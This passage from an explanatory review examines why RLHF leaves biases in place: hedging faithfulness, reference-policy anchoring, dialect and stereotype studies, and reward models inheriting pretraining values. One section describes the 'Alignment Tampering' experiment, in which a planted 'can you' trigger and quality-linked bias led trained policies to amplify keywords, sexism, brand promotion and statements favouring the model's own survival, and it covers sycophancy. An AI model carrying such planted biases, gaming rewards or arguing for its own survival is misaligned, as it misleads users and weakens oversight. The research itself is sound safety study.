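In the second stage, another language model replaces the numbers with ordinary hedges suited to the text and the reader. This stage needs no further reinforcement learning, so a developer can change the style of the hedges without retraining the model. Human judges strongly preferred the results to those of an earlier method that used fixed sentence templates.

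The team trained on 2,000 questions from PopQA and tested on ten datasets. The faithfulness score runs from 0 to 1, and "standard RL" leaves out the self-judgement factor.

| Model | Training | Faithfulness | Accuracy | Brier score (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | None | 0.60 | 31% | 0.33 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Standard RL | 0.77 | 40% | 0.20 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | RLMF | 0.84 | 41% | 0.26 |
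| Qwen3-8B | None | 0.54 | 55% | 0.31 |
| Qwen3-8B | Standard RL | 0.51 | 59% | 0.26 |
| Qwen3-8B | RLMF | 0.83 | 57% | 0.19 |

Liu and colleagues report that RLMF improves faithfulness scores by up to 63% over standard RL. The largest gain was for Qwen, whose score rose from 0.51 to 0.83, partly because standard RL had left it slightly worse than no training. Llama's score rose by 9%. Neither figure measures a reduction in false answers. Compared with standard RL, RLMF raised accuracy by one point for Llama and lowered it by two for Qwen.

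Faithful hedges could still protect users, since people are less likely to accept a false statement when it is hedged. But they could do so only for errors on questions the model answers inconsistently. Faithfulness is also a poor guide to accuracy. On the same ten datasets, GPT-5 had an accuracy of 69% but a faithfulness score of only 0.61, even with a prompt designed to raise that score. Llama with RLMF described its own consistency much better, but failed to answer correctly nearly twice as often as GPT-5.

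## Why does RLHF leave deep-seated bias in place, and can uncertainty help?

RLHF can remove a bias only if the reward model scores less biased answers higher, and often it doesn't. Raters compare individual answers, but many biases show only across hundreds of them. When the reward model scores more and less biased answers equally, training leaves the policy's original tendencies in place. Uncertainty estimates can flag prompts where preference data are thin or raters disagree, but they don't detect biases that the raters or the reward models share.

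A deep-seated bias is a systematic tendency that a model picks up in pretraining and keeps across contexts and through later training. Repeating a popular misconception can be one, but most research concerns social stereotypes. Overt bias appears when the prompt names a group, for example when a model lists unflattering traits for Black people. Covert bias appears when the prompt names no group, in the model's associations or its reactions to cues such as dialect.

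*Large Language Models Are Biased Because They Are Large Language Models* (Resnik, 2025) describes experiments by Valentin Hofmann and colleagues (2024) in which models described African Americans favourably, with words such as "intelligent" and "passionate", but still showed covert prejudice against people who wrote in African American English. The models trained with RLHF seemed to have the strongest covert bias. But these were off-the-shelf models that differed in many ways besides RLHF, so the comparison could not isolate its effect.

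### How the reference policy anchors a bias

The best policy under the RLHF objective gives each response a probability proportional to $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,e^{r/\beta}$. Dividing this formula for one answer, A, by the same formula for another, B, gives

$$\frac{\pi^*(A\mid x)}{\pi^*(B\mid x)}=\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(A\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(B\mid x)}\;e^{(r(x,A)-r(x,B))/\beta}$$

Say the prompt asks for a story about a nurse, and the reference policy makes the nurse a woman in 80 stories out of 100, a ratio of 4 to 1. If the reward model scores both kinds of story equally, the exponential is 1 and the best policy keeps the ratio at 4 to 1. An even split requires stories with a male nurse to score higher by $\beta\ln 4$, or about $1.39\beta$. The table shows the share of raters who would have to prefer the male nurse to produce this gap under the Bradley-Terry formula.

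| Beta | Reward gap for an even split | Raters preferring the rarer answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.39 | 80% |
| 0.2 | 0.28 | 57% |
| 0.01 | 0.014 | 50.3% |

At the low values of $\beta$ common in practice, a slight but consistent preference among raters would outweigh the reference policy. Raters usually have no such preference. A rater who reads one story about a female nurse has no reason to mark it down, because the bias lies in the proportion of such stories, and the reward has no term for proportions. A developer who knew about the bias could add a bonus for male nurses, but it would have to be the right size, since a reward gap of $2.77\beta$ would turn a 4 to 1 ratio of female to male nurses into 1 to 4.

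Dialect bias is even harder for RLHF to correct because preference data compare two answers to the same prompt, while the bias is a difference in how the model answers prompts written in different dialects. If the model recommends a warehouse job to one user and an office job to another who asked the same thing in a different dialect, each recommendation may look sensible to the rater who sees it.

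The calculation applies to false statements too. If the reference policy gives a wrong birthday for the county judge four times as often as the right one, and raters can't tell which date is right, the best policy will keep that four-to-one ratio.

### Dialect bias under three training methods

Barnhart, Akbarian Bafghi and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning to What?*, measured covert bias before and after preference training. They used matched-guise probing, which Hofmann and colleagues had adapted from a 1960 test in which people hear the same words in two accents and judge the speakers. For language models, the researchers put a tweet into a frame such as "He says '…'. He is" and read off the probability of each trait word. They then did the same with a version of the tweet in another dialect. The association score of a trait $t$ is

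$$q(t)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log\frac{p(t\mid x_i)}{p(t\mid y_i)}$$

where $x_i$ is a prompt in African American English and $y_i$ its counterpart in Standard American English. A score of zero means that dialect makes no difference on average, and a score of 0.18 means that the trait is about 20% more likely after African American English. Earlier studies had collected people's ratings of how favourable each trait is, so the team could plot association against favourability. An unbiased model would produce a flat line at zero.

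The team trained Llama 3 8B on Anthropic's preference data for helpfulness and harmlessness with three methods, DPO, ORPO and RLOO. DPO and ORPO both train directly on the preference pairs, but ORPO uses no reference model. RLOO is a form of reinforcement learning that samples several answers to each prompt, four in this case, and compares each answer's reward with the average reward of the others.

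Before training, Llama 3 associated both very unfavourable and very favourable traits with African American English, and neutral ones with Standard American English. All three methods left this pattern largely unchanged, as did longer training and two other preference datasets. Mistral-7B started with a different pattern and also kept it. When the texts in the two dialects differed in content, nearly every model associated less prestigious jobs with African American English. Overt associations, measured by naming the racial group, changed more.

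DPO raised the covert trait scores by an average of 0.175, with a standard deviation of only 0.031, so almost every trait moved by a similar amount and the order of the traits can hardly have changed. The overt scores fell by an average of 0.365, with a standard deviation of 0.232, so some traits moved far more than others.

The pattern also persisted under ORPO, which has no reference policy, so the reference policy can't be the whole explanation. A more likely cause is that the preference data contained little that was relevant to dialect. Barnhart and colleagues acknowledge that data about harmlessness would not necessarily correct this bias, and that they trained only small LoRA adapters, which may change a model less than full training does. They also had GPT-3.5 Turbo translate about 75,000 training examples into African American English to provide the missing exposure. Training on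 these shifted the scores towards that dialect but left the overall pattern in place.

Meta's Llama 3 Instruct, which went through much more extensive post-training, had perhaps the flattest line. The line lay entirely below zero, so the model associated most traits more strongly with Standard American English. The team describes this as a new bias, but it could equally count as progress, because a flat line means that the model no longer treats good and bad traits differently. A uniform offset might only reflect that standard adjectives are less expected after text in another dialect. Covert bias therefore seems possible to change, though hard.

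### Training that made models agree with stereotypes

In some experiments, overt bias got worse after RLHF. Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju (2025), in *More RLHF, More Trust?*, trained three Pythia models and Llama-7B on about 100,000 examples from the same Anthropic data. They asked each model whether it agreed with 1,152 stereotyped statements about 24 demographic groups. The share of "yes" answers rose from under 40% to over 80% with both PPO and DPO.

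Most of the increase came from supervised fine-tuning on the answers that raters had chosen, before any reinforcement learning. One of these answers, to a question about whether blonde people are really dumb, begins "Some stereotypes are well-founded". The fine-tuned model then served as the reference policy for the next stage, so the reference policy can preserve biases from fine-tuning as well as from pretraining.

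Li and colleagues suspect sycophancy, since helpfulness data may teach a model to agree with whatever the user asserts. Their test can't separate this from prejudice because it included no statements that contradicted the stereotypes, so a model that said yes to everything would get the worst possible score. The same habit could explain the study's one improvement, which came on a test where the right answer was always "yes". The models had to say whether each of 983 descriptions of immoral acts was against human morality, and the share they wrongly judged acceptable fell from 56.8% to 38.3% with PPO.

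Accuracy on TruthfulQA also fell by an average of 25%, again mostly during supervised fine-tuning. All four models in this study had 7 billion parameters or fewer. Leng and colleagues found mostly small gains on the same test with newer models, which suggests the result depends on the starting model and the data.

### Neutral answers and what lies beneath them

Post-training has clearly made many models less biased in what they openly write, and it can also make them respond better to instructions. *The Capacity for Moral Self-Correction in Large Language Models* (Ganguli and colleagues, 2023), an early experiment at Anthropic, found that RLHF-trained models gave less biased answers when the prompt told them to avoid stereotypes. The effect appeared in models with about 22 billion parameters or more, and generally grew with model size and further RLHF training. A bias that survives training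 may therefore still be reduced when the prompt tells the model to avoid it.

*The Neutral Mask* (Tam, 2026) examined what happens inside a model when its answers become more balanced. It compared Llama 3.1 8B before and after post-training, which consisted of supervised fine-tuning, selection of the best sampled answers, and DPO, with no reinforcement learning. Given the words "Medicare for All would", the original model wrote that it would be a disaster for the American people, while the post-trained model described the proposal neutrally.

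Tam used a probe from her earlier work, a direction in the model's activations that separates tweets by Republican members of Congress from tweets by Democrats. She ran 84 prompts through both models and measured how far each prompt's activations lay along this direction. The scores ranged from −0.50 to 1.25 in the original model but only from −0.01 to 0.39 in the post-trained one. Five internal features that respond to partisan talking points were active on some prompts in the original model and on none in the post-trained model. Yet in the earlier study, pushing the post-trained model's activations along the direction still made political text more partisan, though sometimes towards the wrong party.

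Tam concludes that post-training cut the link between the model's partisan structure and its output without removing the structure. She acknowledges that the comparison is limited because she trained the probe only on the post-trained model, so the original model's scores can't be read as left or right. The surviving direction also isn't necessarily a bias, since a model has to represent the difference between the parties to summarise both sides fairly. The study does support the claim that the neutrality could be undone, for example by a system that infers a user's party and writes to suit it.

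Kumar, Gupta and colleagues at the company Enkrypt AI (2026) make a similar argument about released models in *Redirected, Not Removed*. They gave seven models about 45,000 prompts covering nine kinds of bias. In their opening example, a model refuses to say whether a Brahmin (from the priestly caste) or a Chamar (from a caste long treated as untouchable) should lead a temple committee. The same model picks "Brahmin" when asked to fill the blank in "The ___ person was considered pure and sacred".

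The team argues that alignment teaches models to resist stereotypes on explicit tests but leaves in place associations that still show up on implicit ones. Their figures only partly support this. The table gives the share of answered prompts on which each model made the stereotypical choice.

| Model | Explicit tasks | Implicit tasks | Fill in the blank | Continue the story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
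| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.53 | 0.62 | 0.99 | 0.15 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.85 | 0.47 | 1.00 | 0.25 |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 0.73 | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.15 |
| Grok-4.1-fast, no reasoning | 0.91 | 0.79 | 0.99 | 0.26 |
| Grok-4.1-fast, reasoning | 0.89 | 0.82 | 0.99 | 0.33 |
| Kimi-K2 | 0.78 | 0.83 | 0.99 | 0.38 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.64 | 0.72 | 0.99 | 0.26 |

Four of the seven models stereotyped more on the explicit tasks than on the implicit ones. For every model, the two implicit tasks (the last two columns) differ more from each other than the explicit and implicit averages do. The answer options may explain this. The fill-in-the-blank task forced the model to name a group, whereas the story task offered a neutral and an irrelevant continuation as well as the stereotyped one. Most models scored below the 0.33 that random choice among the three would give, so they avoided the stereotype when they could.

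Several prompts also asked for the stereotype more or less directly, including one that told the model to assign people to roles "based on common societal perceptions". An accurate answer to such a prompt shows that the model knows the stereotype, not that it would apply it when advising a user. The difference in refusals is more convincing evidence. Models declined to link a caste with a negative description 8.7% of the time and with a positive one 1.0% of the time. For race, the rates were 13.6% and 3.4%. The safeguards seem to respond more to insults than to flattering stereotypes of privileged groups. Because Kumar and colleagues tested only finished models, their results can't show how much of this came from RLHF.

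### Reward models that inherit a bias

In the discussion so far, the bias has not affected the reward. But the reward can also favour the bias, because developers build reward models from pretrained language models. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) examined ten leading reward models built on either Google's Gemma or Meta's Llama. Each model scored every word or word piece in its vocabulary as an answer to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Earlier work compared two reward models from the same developer, trained on the same preference data. The one built on Gemma scored variations of "Love" highest, while the one built on Llama scored "Freedom" highest.

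Across 54 versions of the question, Llama-based reward models gave higher rankings to words about individual achievement, such as "success" and "capability", while Gemma-based ones gave higher rankings to words about relationships. The underlying language models showed the same difference in the probabilities they gave these words, even before instruction tuning.

To test whether preference data would remove the difference, the team trained its own reward models on Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B with identical data and settings. On a set of about 77,000 comparisons, the gap stopped narrowing about a third of the way through training. In separate runs with 13,000 to 106,000 comparisons from another dataset, the gap was smaller with more data, and offsetting most of it took roughly 100,000 comparisons. Reward models built on a third family, Qwen, still differed from the other two after 100,000.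 A pair of reward models from another team showed a striking gap after more than 630,000 comparisons, but their training included a term that preserves the original model's ability to generate text, which may have preserved its preferences too.

This result shows that a bias can reach the policy through both the reference policy and the reward model, although preferring "Love" to "Freedom" harms nobody and one-word answers are far from ordinary use. If the reference policy favours an answer 4 to 1 and the reward model has inherited a half-point preference for it, the optimal policy favours it 6.6 to 1 when beta is 1, and 49 to 1 when beta is 0.2. Changing beta doesn't solve the problem, because a high beta keeps the reference policy's bias and a low one magnifies the reward model's.

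Christian and colleagues did not train any policies, so they did not measure this combined effect. But their data suggest that more preference comparisons help, at least with biases that the comparisons are relevant to.

### Bias that comes bundled with quality

Training can also amplify a bias that no rater likes. Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026) demonstrated this in *Alignment Tampering* with a policy whose better answers were also its biased ones. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B so that, when a prompt contained the words "can you", about half its answers were helpful and safe but kept mentioning "AI", while the rest were poor or harmful and did not mention it.

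GPT-4.1, standing in for human raters, then ranked four answers to each of 5,120 prompts, and the team paired the best answer with the worst. Only the preferred answer contained the keyword in 41% of the pairs, and only the rejected one did in 0.1%. Twenty human participants produced almost the same imbalance. GPT-4.1 did not favor the keyword itself. In a separate test on answers with similar content, it preferred the version without "AI" 79% of the time. But the labels record only which answer won, not why, so the reward model learned to give the keyword higher scores. It scored the version with "AI" higher in 77% of new pairs that were otherwise similar.

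After PPO or DPO on these preferences, the share of answers containing the keyword rose from 19% to 100%. Selecting the best of 16 samples raised it from 20% to 60%. The team got similar increases with nine more serious biases, including sexism, promotion of brands such as Tesla, and statements in favour of the model's own survival. When the biased answers were only slightly better than the others, the keyword rate under best-of-16 selection still tripled, from 11% to 33%. It did not rise when both kinds of answer were equally good.

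The KL penalty for departing from the reference policy offered little protection here. Its weight was 0.001, and the reward model scored the keyword version an average of 0.6 points higher, so the best policy would be practically the same without the penalty.

Choosing the highest-scoring samples still increased the bias when the reward model was unbiased. URM, the uncertainty-aware model by Lou and colleagues, scored the keyword version higher in only 13% of the matched pairs. But the policy's keyword answers were better than its other answers, so URM gave them an average score of 6.4, compared with −0.1 for the others.

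Hahm and colleagues deliberately created the link between bias and quality, and they leave open whether it arises in ordinary training. A weaker link seems plausible there. If the most informative documents on a subject share a political slant, a pretrained model's best answers on that subject may have the same slant. This would not require any intent in the model, although the paper's title might suggest it.

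### Is harmful bias inherent in language models?

Resnik argues that no amount of RLHF can solve the problem, because bias follows from what a language model is. Language models are trained to match the distribution of human text as closely as possible, and he reasons that a model that does this well must capture much of what produced the text, including people's grammar, knowledge of the world and prejudices.

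Resnik illustrates the difficulty with three true statements about nurses: a nurse is a healthcare worker, is likely to wear blue at work, and is likely to wear a dress to a formal occasion. The first is part of what the word means, while the other two just happen to be true. Anyone may use the second to guess who is a nurse, but in many settings it would be wrong to assume from the third that a woman in a dress is more likely to be a nurse than a man in a suit. All three appear in text only as patterns of words that occur together, so, according to Resnik, pretraining gives a model no basis for telling them apart.

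On his account, RLHF then adds the judgements of a small group of people following a developer's instructions, while norms keep changing. It must also keep the model close to its starting point, because the structure that carries the stereotypes is entangled with the structure that makes the model useful. He compares this to squeezing a balloon, which moves the bulge somewhere else.

He answers objections from reviewers and colleagues in the same article. Some asked for evidence of harm. He concedes that he found few systematic studies of harm to actual users, and that most research shows biases in laboratory tests. Others asked how he knows that models don't learn to distinguish meaning from association. He admits that he has no proof, but puts the burden of proof on anyone who claims that they do. Another objection was that people are biased too. He replies that society has long experience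 of countering human prejudice, and that a model's design can be changed. He also accepts that the conclusion might not hold for models trained on carefully selected text or on other data besides text.

His argument is stronger about what pretraining teaches than about what later training can do. Preference data provide the information he finds missing about which patterns people consider unacceptable to use. The anchoring calculation also shows that the original model's pull is finite, and weak when beta is low. A developer who has identified a bias can usually train against it. Fein and colleagues even reduced the bias they found against hedged answers by removing a single direction from the reward model's activations.

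However, each of these remedies requires someone to find the bias first, and there is no complete list of biases to check. This is the hardest part of Resnik's position to answer. *AMBEDKAR* (2025) cites his argument but still proposes to reduce bias when a trained model chooses its words. Resnik would expect such a method to help with the biases its designers had in mind and to miss others.

### What an uncertainty estimate can reveal

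If the main difficulty is finding the bias, it would help to flag suspicious answers automatically, and reward uncertainty can partly do this. Few preference datasets contain much African American English, so a reward model's scores for such prompts may rest on little evidence. Developers could use disagreement within an ensemble, or distance from the training data, to decide where to collect more comparisons. PURM's uncertainty, for instance, was higher for Chinese and Japanese than for English chat.

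Disagreement among raters is another useful signal. Suppose 70% of raters prefer a joke that relies on a stereotype and 30% object to it. The Bradley-Terry gap is 0.85 points in the joke's favour, and with beta at 0.2 the best policy multiplies the odds of the joke over the alternative by 69. A reward model that also predicted how much raters disagree would mark the joke as contested. It would not show which side was right, and it would not mark the joke if every rater missed the stereotype, because there would be no disagreement to predict.

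Penalizing uncertainty can make bias harder to correct. Most methods that do this keep the policy closer to the reference policy where scores are uncertain. Banerjee and colleagues multiply the KL penalty by the variance of the score, so the reward gap needed to even out a 4 to 1 bias becomes $1.39\beta\sigma^2$ when both answers have the same variance. If the variance is 0.5 for prompts in the common dialect and 4 for prompts in a rare one, the gap must be eight times as large to correct the same bias in the rare dialect. The pretrained model's behaviour would persist most for the users with the least preference data.

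The last-layer uncertainty estimate, which measures distance from the compared pairs, could only partly have exposed the keyword in the tampering experiment. Let the first coordinate stand for quality and the second for the keyword. With 100 training pairs in which the preferred answer is ahead on both, and $\lambda$ at 1, the uncertainty is $0.10b$ for a new pair that differs in both ways and $0.71b$ for one that differs only in the keyword. The higher value correctly reflects that no training pair differed only in the keyword. But the policy's answers differ in both ways, so the reward would look reliable during training.

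Ordinary data weakens even the warning about the keyword. Adding 100 pairs that differ only in quality lowers the uncertainty about the keyword from $0.71b$ to $0.14b$. In more than half of the experiment's pairs, neither answer contained the keyword, so a reward model trained on this data could well have been both confident and wrong. An ensemble would have the same problem if all its members learned to reward the keyword.

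Hahm and colleagues tested four existing defences against reward hacking, but none of them penalises reward uncertainty. InfoRM trains the reward model to discard information that does not help to predict preferences. WARM averages the weights of several reward models into one model and does not use their disagreement. RRM adds training pairs that compare an answer to the prompt with an answer to a different prompt, to weaken the link between surface features and winning. The table shows the results with PPO, with win rates measured against the policy before PPO and ties counted as half a win.

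| Reward model | Highest keyword rate | Highest win rate |
|---|---|---|
| WARM | 100% | over 90% |
| RRM | 67% | 70% |
| InfoRM | 59% | 64% |

RRM and InfoRM limited the bias, but the policy then improved much less. When the team instead selected the best of several samples, the bias rose with all three defences. The fourth defence, iterative RLHF, collects new preferences on the improved policy's answers and retrains the reward model. It did little for three rounds, but by the fifth it had largely stopped the bias from growing, because the keyword appeared in nearly all the new answers and no longer predicted which would win. Quality also rose more slowly in that round. The study used URM and QRM, another model that predicts a range of scores, only as outside judges and applied no uncertainty penalty to their scores.

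The team's own detection method uses the policy's answers instead of the reward model's uncertainty. It samples 512 answers to a prompt and checks whether they fall into two separate groups, one with higher rewards. The method flagged 50 of 200 prompts for the biased policy and 2 of 200 for an ordinary one. The most common two-word phrase in the flagged prompts was "can you", the trigger the team had planted. The method was less reliable at identifying individual prompts, since 56% of those it flagged did not contain the trigger.

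Factual uncertainty is no better at exposing a stereotype. A model that fills the blank with "Brahmin" in all 20 attempts has zero semantic entropy, just like a model that names the correct capital city every time. Calibration doesn't help either. If 88% of nurses in some country were women, a model that predicted "woman" with 88% confidence would be perfectly calibrated, but using that prediction to decide whom to interview for a nursing job would still be wrong. Matched pairs of prompts, like those in the dialect experiments, can reveal this kind of bias because they differ only in a feature that should not matter. They need no uncertainty estimate, but someone has to decide which feature to change.
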